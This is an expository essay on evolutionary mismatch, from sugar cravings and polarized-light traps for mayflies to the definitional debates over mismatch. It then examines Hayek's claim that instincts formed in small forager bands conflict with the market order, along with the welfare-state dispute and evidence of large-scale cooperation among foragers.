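# Mismatch between the environment that shaped a disposition and the one it acts in

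## Dispositions, the environment that shapes them and the one they act in

A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond to certain cues in a certain way. It can be inborn, like a baby's liking for sweet tastes, learned, like the habit of queuing, or trained into a machine by engineers. Dispositions form because some ways of responding do better than others and so persist, through natural selection, imitation and teaching, or a training procedure. The conditions in which a disposition formed are its shaping environment, and the conditions in which it now operates are its acting environment. Usually the two are so similar that there is no need to distinguish them. A mismatch is a difference between them that stops a disposition from producing the effects it was selected for.

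Biologists described mismatch long before the term appeared in 1988. *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, by Bourrat and Griffiths, traces the idea to the founders of modern evolutionary theory, who called it adaptive lag, and cites an author who in 1922 blamed poor mental health on the plight of a cave man in the modern city. Outside biology, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that instincts from life in small bands of foragers fit badly with the market order, and AI researchers describe a related failure in trained systems, called goal misgeneralization. Training is the phase in which a procedure adjusts an AI system's internal parameters until the system does well on a chosen set of situations, and deployment is its later use on whatever situations come up. Distribution shift is a change in the kind or frequency of situations between training and deployment.

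### The taste for sugar

Newborns respond to a sweet taste by sucking and making pleased faces, and *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reviews research that found signs of this liking even in the womb. *The Human Sweet Tooth* sets out the usual explanation, which is that sweetness marked food as nourishing and safe, because sugar contains calories and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) write the disposition as an if-then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. This was a good rule where food was scarce and ripe fruit was soon gone.

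People now follow the same rule in front of shelves of soft drinks. In the UK, only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep within the recommended limit for free sugars (roughly, the sugar that manufacturers and cooks add, plus the sugar in honey, syrup and juice). Price and advertising presumably account for some of the excess, but they build on a liking for sweetness that existed before them.

Selection left people with a liking for sweetness rather than an understanding of what sweet food is good for, because it works through differences in how many offspring survive. Two foragers who eat the same fruit get the same calories from it, even if only one knows why the fruit is good, so that knowledge makes no difference to how many children either of them raises. An animal also can't inspect the calories in a fruit before biting into it, but a receptor on its tongue registers the taste at once.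 So animals inherit the receptor and an urge to eat what tastes sweet. The urge helped animals survive because sweet things in the environment that shaped it carried energy and no poison, which may not be true in the next environment. Ethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, is both sweet and poisonous. Dogs with a normal sense of taste will drink it, and it causes a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

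Animals also evaluate sweet food after swallowing it, so this picture is a little too simple. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without sweet taste receptors still come to prefer sugar, and that sugar activates a gut-to-brain circuit that artificial sweeteners do not, though both activate the same receptors on the tongue. Given a choice between sugar and an equally sweet calorie-free sweetener, mice settle on the sugar within 48 hours. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* adds that silencing the nerve pathway from the gut prevents this learned preference but leaves the inborn attraction to sweetness intact. Some sugars that the body cannot use for energy also activate the gut circuit, so the circuit may only provide a second cue. But *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* found that mice much prefer flavours paired with glucose to flavours paired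 with a similar sugar they cannot use, so something in the animal registers the energy itself.

A disposition can thus rest on several cues, some of them very close to the payoff. A sensor that confirms the calories are real, for example, protects a mouse from being misled by saccharin. But the same sensor would steer an animal with too much to eat towards sugar, even though energy was only worth having because food was scarce.

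### An invented example with numbers

An invented example illustrates the role of reliability. Some people are disposed to help whoever visibly asks. Helping takes 1 unit from the helper, who gets 3 back if the asker later reciprocates. If *p* is the share of askers who reciprocate, each act of help yields the helper 3*p* − 1 units on average.

In a village where 90% reciprocate, helping yields an average of 2.7 − 1, or +1.7, each time. If the same people move to a city where 10% reciprocate, the average is 0.3 − 1, or −0.7. Over a hundred requests, a gain of 170 becomes a loss of 70. Helping breaks even when one in three reciprocate, which is the 1 given up divided by the 3 returned. The helpers' disposition never included *p* and has not changed. They still help when they see an outstretched hand, but that cue is now a worse predictor of reciprocation.

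Even in the village, one act of help in ten goes unrewarded. That isn't a mismatch, since any rule for acting under uncertainty has some error rate. Bourrat and Griffiths make this point about bodies that adjust, before birth or in infancy, to the conditions they can expect later. In a noisy environment, even the best possible rule will sometimes get those conditions wrong, and these errors cause some ill health even when the environment hasn't changed. Many possible environments also lie between the village and the city. At a 50% reward rate, each act yields +0.5, so helping has lost most of its value but is still better than refusing.

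The example leaves out learning. A helper who remembered the defaulters would soon stop helping them, and over enough generations selection might also reduce the number of indiscriminate helpers. A bad cue does lasting damage only where the environment changes faster, or further, than learning and selection can adjust. Bourrat and Griffiths consider this gap between the scale of change and the capacity to adapt the core of the mismatch idea in medicine.

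### Evolutionary traps

Sometimes the corrections have no time to work. On warm late-summer nights in 2012 and 2013, female mayflies of the species *Ephoron virgo* flew up the Danube to a lamp-lit bridge in northern Hungary, and masses of them laid their eggs on the road. Szaz, Horvath and colleagues worked out why in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015). Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, which is light whose waves vibrate mostly in one plane. Asphalt under street lamps reflects the same kind of light. When the researchers placed test lights above the river, the horizontally polarized ones drew on average 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as the unpolarized ones. The bridge lamps drew the insects up from the river, and the shining asphalt then drew them down to lay, until mayflies and eggs covered the road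 in a layer several centimetres thick. The females die soon after laying, so they cannot learn from the mistake.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) named such cases in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. An evolutionary trap arises when a sudden change separates a cue from the outcome that used to go with it, and the animals' response to the cue then lowers their survival or reproduction. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the term for the most severe cases, in which animals prefer the option that is worst for them. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural water polarizes 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while man-made surfaces commonly polarize 80% to 99%. An insect that heads for the strongest signal will therefore choose a road over a river. The cue has become stronger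 as well as less reliable, unlike the cue in the invented example, whose strength stayed constant.

A surprisingly simple change to the environment can remedy a mismatch without altering the organism. Solar panels attract egg-laying aquatic insects by polarizing light, and experimenters cut the attraction 10- to 26-fold by adding white, non-polarizing borders to the panels. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presents this work as a model of how to study mismatch.

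A misleading cue does not attract every species that could respond to it. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues placed four metal trays, two that polarized light strongly and two that did so weakly, beside natural water at sites in western Mexico. At every site, only some of the local dragonfly and damselfly species showed interest in the trays. Only 6 of the 136 recorded insects were female, and females choose where to lay eggs. The researchers think some species may give priority to other cues, such as the water's temperature, depth or smell. They also consider that selection may already have removed the susceptible species, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

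Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, observe that researchers have used "trap" almost exclusively for other species and have usually used "mismatch" for people, which may have led those who study human behaviour to look less closely at the cues involved.

### Whether a mismatch has to be harmful

Every mismatch so far has harmed somebody, and Lloyd and colleagues, a group of philosophers and biologists, make harm part of the definition. (They wrote their tutorial in 2012 and circulated it for years before a journal published it, which is why a 2016 article could reply to it.) They define a mismatch as a negative consequence of putting a trait T, which evolved in environment E1, into another environment E2. The harm is usually to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, but harm to welfare also counts, as with a disease of old age that barely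 affects how many children people have. T need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, perhaps because fearlessness saved them time or perhaps because nothing selected against it, and in either case the loss is disastrous when predators arrive. If T is neutral or beneficial in E2, Lloyd and colleagues do not call it a mismatch.

In *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, the philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2016) defines a mismatch as a deviation in the environment that prevents a trait from producing its selected effects or impairs its ability to do so. A trait's selected effects are the ones that explain why it spread. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The definition leaves open whether a mismatch is good or bad for the organism. Someone who lives mostly indoors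 burns on a sudden day in the sun, and the burn is bad, but a life with roofs and clothes may be better on the whole.

Cofnas's test case is a mouse in a world without cats. Mice may well have mechanisms whose selected effect is escape from cats, and where there are no cats, these mechanisms never produce that effect. This is a mismatch by Cofnas's definition, even though the mice are much better off. It isn't one by the definition of Lloyd and colleagues, because nothing bad has happened.

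Bourrat and Griffiths agree with Lloyd and colleagues, whose view is consistent with every definition they have come across in evolutionary medicine. They argue that the mouse copes perfectly well, since it stops being frightened and no longer bears the physical strain of fear. Mice that grow up in safety also develop lower levels of stress hormone and explore more. And because mice have always lived among some houses with cats and some without, a house without a cat is part of the environment they evolved in. In Bourrat and Griffiths' own example, an animal thrives on a single new food that happens to be an ideal diet, so it has no use for its evolved ways of balancing one food against another. Cofnas would have to call this animal badly mismatched, and they cannot see what a medical researcher would gain from that.

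The last part of the answer about the mouse works for a single house but not for the whole world. If there were no cats anywhere, the patchwork of safe and dangerous houses would be gone, though the mouse could still relax. But the disagreement is largely about what the word "mismatch" is for. Medicine tries to explain disease, so a definition that includes harm suits it. Cofnas's definition is better for someone who wants to know whether an old disposition will work in a new environment, because it separates whether the disposition still does what it was selected for from whether anyone is worse off if it doesn't, and these questions need separate evidence.

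"Harmful" also needs a baseline, as the invented helpers show. At 50% reciprocation their disposition is impaired, so Cofnas would count a mismatch. They are worse off than they were in the village, but still 0.5 better off each time than people who never help. Lloyd and colleagues mostly write of detriment and sometimes of relative detriment, and whether the helpers count as mismatched depends on which wording is used. Harm alone is not enough for a mismatch on either account. Yong and colleagues warn against calling every kind of strain a mismatch, since grief after a loss or anxiety under threat can be the normal working of a disposition in the conditions that shaped it.

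### Four ways for a trait to fail

Cofnas classifies mismatches by the stage at which things go wrong. One possibility is that a trait may fail to develop properly. For example, human hands were selected for grasping, but exposure to thalidomide in the womb can stop arms and hands from forming properly. A milder case is the short-sightedness that genetically prone people develop from learning to read as children.

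A trait can also develop normally but no longer work. Before the industrial revolution, nearly all peppered moths in England were white with black spots, a pattern that hid them on lichen-covered trees. Factory smoke killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. The moths developed as before but were now easy to see.

In the other two types, the organism has to read its surroundings and act on what it reads, and it may misread them. A jackdaw reared by a human will later court humans (though not the one who reared it), because young jackdaws form their idea of a mate from whoever is around. The mayflies on the bridge are another example, and a much-discussed finding about people is probably one too. About half of participants cooperate in an anonymous, one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Cofnas reports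 the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's hypothesis that players act as if they would meet again because ancestral dealings were always face to face and could always recur, so the mechanisms that govern exchange do not respond to cues that a dealing is anonymous or will not be repeated. The cooperation would also fit players who understand the game and care about the stranger.

Finally, an organism can read the situation correctly and respond wrongly. Cats hunt by stalking, pouncing, killing and eating, with a separate urge for each step. In the wild, prey may escape at any point, so a cat has to stalk far more often than it gets to eat, and the strength of each urge matches how often the cat has to perform that step. Cofnas retells what happens when someone shuts a cat in a room and lets in mice, one after another, that cannot get away. The cat correctly recognizes each mouse, but after eating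 several it kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and in the end only stalks.

The line between misreading and wrong response is not always this clear. Cofnas classes refined sugar as a misreading because it is an exaggerated version of a natural signal. Diet cola is clearly misread, since it tastes sweet but contains no sugar. But someone who drinks a regular cola has correctly detected sugar and gets the calories, so one could equally say that the reading is accurate and the response, "eat it immediately", is now wrong.

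### The objection that anything can be called old or new

Claims of mismatch assume that we can tell which features of the present environment are new, and critics have doubted that we can. Cofnas takes up a dispute over Kanazawa's view that general intelligence evolved to deal with evolutionary novelty. Kanazawa counts vegetarianism and liberalism as novel because, until recently, everyone's ancestors ate meat and did not go out of their way to help distant strangers. Cofnas concedes that one can argue the reverse with a little ingenuity. Every society has food taboos, and vegetarians might be one more moral tribe. Liberalism might be the cooperative ethic of hunter-gatherers on a larger scale. A theory about responses to novelty predicts nothing if the same thing can be classed as either familiar or novel.

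Cofnas replies that the question is whether a feature of modern life keeps a particular trait from producing its selected effects, not whether it resembles something in the past. This is a causal question, and the answer may well be mixed, with one feature partly familiar and partly novel. Lloyd and colleagues make the idea more concrete than Cofnas does by insisting that each trait has its own ancestral environment. The enzyme that plants use to fix carbon, and that oxygen disrupts, has the oxygen-free air of the early Earth as its ancestral environment. The civic habits that helped or hindered regional governments in Italy in the 1970s have one that is about a thousand years old. Whether the modern world is novel therefore depends on the trait in question.

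The reply is good, but it depends on knowing what the selected effects were, which can be hard to find out. Cofnas asserts that the definition can settle the hard cases but does not demonstrate this with vegetarianism or liberalism. Even the taste for sugar is hard to classify. If its selected effect was to obtain calories, it does that better than ever and there is no mismatch. If its selected effect was to lead people to the food that best serves their survival, it often fails. Choosing between such descriptions takes evidence. Lloyd and colleagues say a strong case needs a definite population and trait, evidence that the trait existed in the earlier environment and of what it did there, proof of harm in the present one, and a mechanism that links the two. Experimenters could supply nearly all of this for insects and solar panels, since ponds still exist. But the conditions that shaped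 human social behaviour have mostly gone, and the best substitute that Lloyd and colleagues can suggest is studying present-day hunter-gatherers, with caution about what they can stand in for.

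## Hayek's argument that small-band instincts do not fit the market order

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, the theme of his life's work was spontaneous order, which arises when many people follow rules and nobody designs the result, as with languages and market prices. In his last books, Hayek asked why so many people resent the market order when, as he saw it, most of them owe their lives to it. He answered with a claim of mismatch, though he used the words "atavism" (the return of an ancestral trait) and "anachronistic".

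### From "social justice" to socialism as a whole

In October 1976 Hayek gave a lecture in Sydney called "The Atavism of Social Justice", which he published in *Social Justice, Socialism & Democracy* (1979). After more than ten years of trying to find out what "social justice" means, he had concluded that it means nothing in a society of free people (p. 3). He reasoned that justice concerns how people act, and since nobody in a market acts to hand out incomes, their distribution cannot be just or unjust. To explain why an empty phrase had dominated politics for about a century, he argued that people have inherited instincts from a much older kind of society, and that these instincts do not apply to the present one (p. 5).

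Hayek returned to the subject in "The Three Sources of Human Values", the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), whose third volume first appeared in 1979. He was answering a book by G. E. Pugh that recognised two kinds of human value, those that genes determine and those that people reach by rational thought. Hayek objected that Pugh had left out the most important kind. On his account, values have three sources. Instincts are the oldest and hardly change. Next is the source Pugh left out, everything that people have learned by imitation and teaching, which nobody designed and few understand. Deliberate choice is the most recent and has added only a "thin layer" of rules (p. 160).

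The rules of the market come from the middle source of values, between instinct and reason, and they can conflict with the instincts. Someone who believes that every value must be either inborn or reasoned out will find these rules arbitrary, since they satisfy no inborn feeling and nobody can produce the reasoning behind them. Hayek nevertheless thought the whole market order rested on them. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, traces the evolutionary side of this argument to the research on psychology that Hayek took up again in 1945.

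*The Fatal Conceit* (1988) grew out of a plan for a public debate, probably in Paris, between leading socialists and defenders of the market over whether socialism had been a mistake. The debate never took place, and the manifesto Hayek wrote instead became a book. He fell ill before the final draft was complete, and his editor, W. W. Bartley, prepared it for the press. The book's argument was broader than Hayek's in 1976, when he wanted to explain the hold of one phrase. He now called a longing for the life of the noble savage the main source of the collectivist tradition (p. 19).

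### The steps of the argument

In the Sydney lecture, Hayek says that humans lived in food-sharing hunting bands of about 50 for at least a hundred times as long as the 10,000 years since (p. 5). In the epilogue, he puts the bands at 15 to 40 people and estimates that the instincts formed over perhaps 50,000 generations, compared with 500 since then, or only 100 for most people's ancestors (pp. 160–161). Band members all knew each other and pursued aims that they could all see, chiefly food and shelter. Anyone left alone soon died. Hayek concludes that people inherited instincts of solidarity and altruism that applied only to members of their own group (p. 12).

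Hayek uses "the extended order" to mean cooperation among people who do not know each other and need not want the same things. His example in the Sydney lecture is early traders who took boatloads of flint axes from Britain across the Channel and exchanged them for amber and probably wine (p. 7). They could have given the axes to neighbours who would have used them well. Instead they looked only for the best price and so supplied complete strangers, and Hayek thinks this improved the strangers' lives far more than a gift would have improved the neighbours'. The traders did not have to know who wanted axes or why, because they could tell from the prices offered where axes were scarce.

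In the epilogue's words, trade like this requires "withholding from the known needy neighbours" things they could use, in order to serve unknown people (p. 165). The learned rules that make it possible concern property, honesty, contract, competition and privacy, and most of them are prohibitions. Some of them feel harsh. According to the Sydney lecture, an employer who hires a less efficient worker out of sympathy, or a business that spares an incompetent competitor, fails in a duty to the public (p. 13).

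The argument also needs the premise that the old instincts have survived, since instincts that had stopped working might have died out. Hayek argues that ten or twenty thousand years is far too short for genetic change to replace inborn responses, and that many people's ancestors joined the extended order only a few hundred years ago. Yet people from all these backgrounds seem equally able to learn its rules, so he infers that the rules are learned and that the old instincts remain underneath (p. 16). He treats the slowness of genetic change as obvious and offers no genetic evidence for it.

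So people live by rules that forbid much of what they would like to do, and they cannot see the benefits because these go mostly to strangers. Their feelings conflict with these rules. Hayek therefore calls the demand that some authority give everyone what they deserve "strictly an atavism" (epilogue, p. 165).

An instinct that everybody has always had cannot by itself explain why socialism became strong when it did. Hayek gives two other causes. He says that most people in the West used to be farmers, craftsmen or merchants, or worked beside one, and so learned the rules of the market by daily practice. More and more of them now grow up as members of large organizations, where they never practise these rules, and the instincts resurface (pp. 164–165). He also blames the mistaken belief that if people were able to make one set of social rules, they can design a better one. A 2022 Econlib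 post, which restates the thesis with approval, adds that educated people feel the pull of these instincts as much as anyone else.

Hayek describes the band somewhat differently in his three texts. In the Sydney lecture it has an alpha male and a strict order of dominance, and its members get different shares of the prey according to their importance to the group (p. 5). In the epilogue Hayek quotes Pugh's remark that early societies shared scarce resources roughly in proportion to need, and calls it "probably true enough" (pp. 161–162). In the 1988 text the leader is less prominent, and members coordinate mostly through shared aims. These bands should have produced different instincts. People whose ancestors shared by rank should be fairly comfortable with inequality as long as the chief approves of it, while people whose ancestors shared by need should object. In all three versions, somebody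 settles the shares by looking at who people are and what they have done or lack. Prices depend on neither merit nor need, so this weaker claim may be enough for Hayek's purpose. Evidence on foragers would have to show whether any such band was typical.

### Neighbours, charitable appeals and outsiders

On page 13 of *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek says the extended order could not have grown if people had gone on obeying the command to treat all men as neighbours. This is partly because time is limited. Someone with ten hours a week to spare for neighbours could give twenty of them half an hour each, but a million would get less than a twentieth of a second each. In the Sydney lecture, Hayek argues more generally that when people extend the same rules to everyone, they must give up any old obligation that they cannot owe to everyone (p. 13). He adds, without giving a source, that he has been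 told of communities in Africa where custom obliges an enterprising young man to share whatever he earns with all his kin, so that a higher income only brings more claimants (p. 14).

Hayek's next example is someone who responds to every charitable appeal in the media. He argues that this would distract people from what they do best and probably make them tools of particular interest groups, without properly curing the misfortunes that moved them. This is the weakest of the three examples, since hardly anyone proposes to answer every appeal. Someone who keeps to their own trade and donates to a relief organization is also using the division of labour among strangers that Hayek admires.

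Hayek's last example, which he gives one sentence, is that people have to curb their instinctive aggression towards outsiders if the same rules are to hold across borders. This extends his argument to unkind instincts. A tariff that voters support because they dislike foreigners would be as much an atavism as a tax they support because they pity the poor. In practice, Hayek applies the argument almost entirely to generosity.

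The command to treat others as neighbours also raises a difficulty about instinct, because it is a religious teaching. The Sydney lecture describes a long tribal stage between the band and the market, and dates to it the codes of ethics that entered the monotheistic religions, with their duties to the "neighbour" (p. 8). If so, Hayek's leading example is at least partly a learned rule. Hayek concedes in *The Fatal Conceit* that nobody can precisely separate what people inherit from what they learn in infancy (p. 17). But the premise that genes change slowly explains only why an inborn disposition would persist. If the wish for a just distribution comes from sermons and stories, it has lasted because each generation taught it to the next, and Hayek would have to explain why this teaching survived when others did not.

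### Why people still need the instincts

Hayek would keep these instincts, because the extended order contains many smaller orders, such as families and voluntary groups, in which solidarity and altruism still help people work together. He writes that applying the rules of the small group to the whole of civilisation would destroy it, and that always applying the rules of the extended order to more intimate groups would "crush them". So people must learn to live in "two sorts of world at once" (p. 18).

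Market rules would crush families and friendships, as Hayek says, because parents who charged their children the market price for supper, or friends who helped each other move house only under contract, would soon have no family or friendship left. The small-band disposition is the right one in these settings, but people need to be able to tell which setting they are in, which Hayek thinks is hard.

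Searles (2015), in *The Welfare State and Moral Sentiments*, calls this the two-worlds hypothesis and regrets that Hayek put it in such binary terms. Firms, churches and clubs use shared goals as well as shared rules, and some sympathy enters into nearly all human dealings. Searles therefore prefers a spectrum, along which coordination depends gradually less on sympathy and more on prices. This is surely more accurate, but it makes the charge of atavism harder to apply, because it is no longer enough to say that a feeling belongs to the wrong world. Somebody has to show that a particular institution, such as a national health service, lies too far along the spectrum for solidarity to help run it.

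### Where the claim fits among the kinds of mismatch

In terms of Cofnas's four types, the social instincts develop normally on Hayek's account, and most of the trouble is misreading. When someone in a band got a poor share of the meat, another person had divided it, and it made sense to be angry with that person. A poor income in a market gives the same cue, but nobody allotted it. As Hayek said in the Sydney lecture, "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes" (p. 4). On this view, people who call the outcome unjust are looking for a distributor who does not exist.

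By contrast, if the traders had given their flint axes to their neighbours, they would have read the cue correctly, because the neighbours did need axes. But direct generosity, which was the best response available to a band, is no longer the best available, so in Cofnas's scheme it is a wrong response.

Hayek's claim fits the definitions of mismatch less well than it fits the types. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road loses her own eggs, but a voter who follows the sharing instinct may well benefit, and if Hayek is right, the harm falls on the whole population through a less productive economy. Cofnas would ask whether the market stops solidarity from having the effects it was selected for. Those effects were presumably mutual help among people who depended on each other, and solidarity still has them in families. The worst harm is also hypothetical. Hayek says that band rules would destroy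 civilisation if people applied them everywhere, but most of the time learned rules restrain people's instincts, whereas mayflies have no such restraint.

### Counting people

Hayek judges the success of learned rules by population. At the opening of *The Fatal Conceit*, he writes that these rules spread through "the comparative increase of population and wealth" among the groups that followed them (p. 6). He later says that destroying the market for the sake of socialist ideals would amount to condoning the death of billions (p. 120). His measure applies to whole populations, so it does not depend on whether a trader who refused his neighbours raised more children than a generous one.

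In the epilogue, Hayek credits the rules with an immense growth of the human race, but he is "not so certain" that they have increased anyone's pleasure (p. 163). Caldwell finds the same caution as early as 1960, when Hayek wrote that new knowledge might not bring more satisfaction. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek remarks that Columbus seems to have seen at once that the people he met led lives more gratifying to human instinct (p. 18).

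Whether growth looks good or bad can depend on the measure used. Suppose that 100 people each have an income of 10. Trade expands, their incomes rise to 11, and another 100 people, who would otherwise have died as children, live on 4 each. The population has doubled and total income has risen from 1,000 to 1,500, but the average has fallen from 10 to 7.5. Hayek makes this point without figures, against people who take a falling average as proof that growth makes the poor poorer (p. 123). Nobody in the example has lost anything, but someone who cares about the average will think the change bad, while someone who counts lives will think it very good. If the second hundred resent living beside people with nearly three times their income, a measure of happiness has to include that resentment, but a count of lives leaves it out.

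If the mismatch is measured by happiness, it supports the opposite conclusion. People with band instincts then suffer from the market even when it works perfectly, because it keeps frustrating feelings they cannot get rid of. The natural remedy would be to change the environment, as with the white borders on solar panels. Hayek himself proposes a change of this kind. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he concedes that an abstract society does not satisfy people's emotional needs, and he wants to hand most public services back to local authorities, partly because this would probably revive a communal spirit (pp. 146–147).

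Population growth is also less informative about rich countries. Hayek notes that it has always been fastest at the edges of the developed economies and that no fairly wealthy group keeps it up (p. 128). He can instead appeal to the number of people an order can support. This is enough for his case against socialism, since he only has to assume that mass starvation is terrible and can leave open whether a large population is better than a smaller and happier one. But an argument from mass starvation applies to abolishing markets, and is little help in judging a reform that would make a country slightly poorer and its people slightly more content.

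### Whether an ancient origin counts against a policy

Even if every step so far is correct, it doesn't follow that redistribution is a mistake. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). For example, parents' love for their children is at least as old as the hunting band, and nobody thinks its age counts against it.

In the second of his Australian lectures, Hayek calls it a truism that premises about cause and effect alone yield no conclusion about what ought to be (p. 20). In *The Fatal Conceit* he explicitly denies committing the genetic or naturalistic fallacy. He denies that traditions are good because they survived, and says that he attaches no moral value to cockroaches, which have also survived (p. 27). This does not address the worry that he treats feelings as bad because they are old.

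Hayek's main argument is economic. Early in *The Fatal Conceit* he concedes that if socialists were right about how economies work, "we might be obliged" to make incomes conform to moral principles, even if that meant central control of resources (p. 6). His case therefore depends on a factual claim about knowledge, not on the age of the instincts.

Hayek argues that the knowledge an economy depends on (who can do what, which materials are running short, which customers have changed their minds) is scattered among millions of people, and much of it changes daily. No authority could collect it in time, but prices make that unnecessary. Suppose a port starts building wind turbines and needs welders. Welders' wages go up there, and a welder at a garage 300 miles away moves to the port, perhaps without having heard of the turbines. The higher wage signals where welders are needed, not how much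 they deserve, and the garage's other mechanics get no rise although they work just as hard. If an authority decided that equal effort deserves equal pay, the difference in wages would disappear, and the welder would have no reason to move unless ordered to. Hayek concludes that any attempt to match pay to "our atavistic conception of distributive justice" must destroy the effective use of scattered knowledge (p. 169).

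Atavism explains why a policy is popular, but whether the policy is a mistake depends on the economics. If the economic argument against it is wrong, the policy is sound, and calling its appeal atavistic is no longer a criticism.

The origin of a feeling can still affect how much weight it deserves. Once people know how the liking for sweetness arose, they can no longer take a pudding's pleasant taste as a sign that it will nourish them, though this does not show that the pudding is bad for them. Similarly, if the sense that an income is unfair formed where somebody always did the sharing, the feeling alone is poor evidence about an economy where nobody does. This removes one argument for redistribution but does not affect others, such as the argument that everyone would want insurance against bad luck.

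The economic argument is also stronger against some policies than others, and it is strongest against a planner who sets all wages. A tax on income, followed by payments to the poor, weakens the signal, but the welder still gains something by moving. How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. Hayek admits in the second lecture that his disputes with socialists often come down to the probable magnitude of effects, and that both sides must often concede they have no conclusive proof (p. 18).

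Hayek's argument against moderate redistribution relies on a political prediction, not on dispersed knowledge. He argues that a government raising one group's income cannot refuse the next group whose votes it needs, and so moves step by step towards controlling every price (pp. 23–24). Half a century later, the large welfare states of western Europe still have working markets, which counts against this prediction.

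### The dispute over the welfare state

The economists Christina Fong, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis drew a very different lesson from similar premises. In a 2005 chapter, "Reciprocity and the Welfare State", they called the modern welfare state a remarkable achievement and asked why voters support such large transfers to strangers. They argued that the welfare state fits deeply held norms of reciprocity, which they, like Hayek, trace to evolved social instincts. They advised governments to work with these norms, since people are willing to be generous to those worse off who have tried to help themselves. They cited Hayek as an ally because he had also seen that support for redistribution comes from something other than selfishness.

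Searles agrees with them about the psychology but objects to how they used Hayek. They quoted his sentence about atavism without the word "strictly", his italics and his reference to "organized power", and they never addressed his charge that these feelings do not suit a large society. Comparing the two versions confirms this. A policy's appeal to old instincts may explain its popularity, but Hayek was warning about exactly this kind of appeal, so it cannot also serve as the reply to him.

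Searles then uses Adam Smith to argue that the charge is correct. Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He grieves sincerely and sleeps well, though he would lie awake all night if he knew he would lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting China perish to save the finger. Searles concludes that sympathy does good when people can act on it, and fades with distance when they can only look on. Voters want the warmth of a small band, but a welfare state leaves most citizens looking on. Officials decide, taxes are compulsory, and the money moves whether or not the taxpayer feels anything for the recipient.

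This is a persuasive account of disappointment. It is less successful as proof of a mismatch, because it shows that the welfare state does not run on sympathy. Pensions arrive on the due date because a statute requires it. That makes the system look much more like Hayek's extended order, in which strangers deal with each other under general rules, than like a band sharing out a kill. The instincts may explain why people voted for the welfare state, but the institution can work without them. Searles would have to show separately that it works badly, which would require the economic argument he mentions only in passing.

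Hayek's own position was also narrower than the one Searles uses him to defend. In the Sydney lecture, he sets aside whatever people may do outside the market to provide "a decent minimum" for those whom it fails (p. 11). In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he goes further and endorses a flat minimum income for everyone who cannot earn that much in the market (pp. 142–143). Both involve large transfers to strangers, and he does not call either of them atavistic. He objects to governments using their power to decide how much one group should earn relative to another, for example by setting the pay of farmers and miners according to what voters feel each group deserves.

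## Evidence for and against Hayek's picture of the human past

A claim of mismatch about people depends on what the environment that shaped a disposition was like, what disposition it left, and what that disposition does in the environment where it now acts. Hayek inferred people's instincts from life in bands of 15 to 50 people who all knew each other. If foragers also spent time in much larger groups, or traded regularly with outsiders, that inference fails, even if today's voters have exactly the feelings Hayek attributed to them.

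### Cooperation in groups of hundreds

In 1771 the explorer Samuel Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou together near the Coppermine River in northern Canada. They used a driveline, a long row of stone piles and brush that steers a herd towards waiting hunters. Some drivelines in the far north were up to 50 km long. Boyd and Richerson (2022) collected cases like this in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* because many scholars believe that mobile foragers seldom cooperated in groups larger than a band of 20 or 30. An Inuit household needed 30 hides a year, all from caribou killed in early autumn, and a lone hunter with a bow rarely succeeded, so families depended on the drive. Rifles later made small hunts effective, which is probably why twentieth-century anthropologists seldom saw large ones.

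Foragers also worked and fought together in groups of hundreds. Every spring the Yurok of northern California put a weir, a fence that holds back fish, across the Klamath River. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir, and after ten days they took it down so the salmon could continue upstream. In Alaska, 350 to 400 Iñupiaq raiders once attacked a village of about 600 people, whose defenders drove them back onto a field of sharpened caribou bones.

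Kinship and returned favours don't easily explain cooperation in groups of this size. Everyone notices a shirker in a hunting party of 25, but when 300 people fight, one man who hangs back hardly changes the outcome, and anyone who punishes him bears the whole burden of doing so. Most of the 300 are also not close relatives. Boyd and Richerson conclude that selection shaped human psychology for cooperation in both large and small groups, with help from language, intelligence and norms that people learn from each other.

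They direct this conclusion against what they call the mismatch hypothesis, which is almost the reverse of Hayek's claim. According to that hypothesis, people evolved to help their bandmates and now help strangers by mistake. Kanazawa explains cooperation in one-shot games in much the same way. On this view, the old instincts make large societies more cooperative, whereas Hayek thought those instincts hindered such societies. Both views assume that ancestral groups were small, so evidence of large ones counts against both.

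The evidence from communal hunts counts less against Hayek, though, because the people at a caribou drive could see the herd and each other, and they all wanted hides. Hayek contrasted people who pursue an aim they can all see with people who cooperate without sharing one, and by that standard a drive with 500 people is in the same category as a band. The hunts show that solidarity reached well beyond a circle of close acquaintances, but not that anyone's ancestors were used to using prices to decide what to do. If anything, they support Hayek's opponents, who want large groups to pursue common goals, although a few hundred hunters are a much smaller group than a nation of millions.

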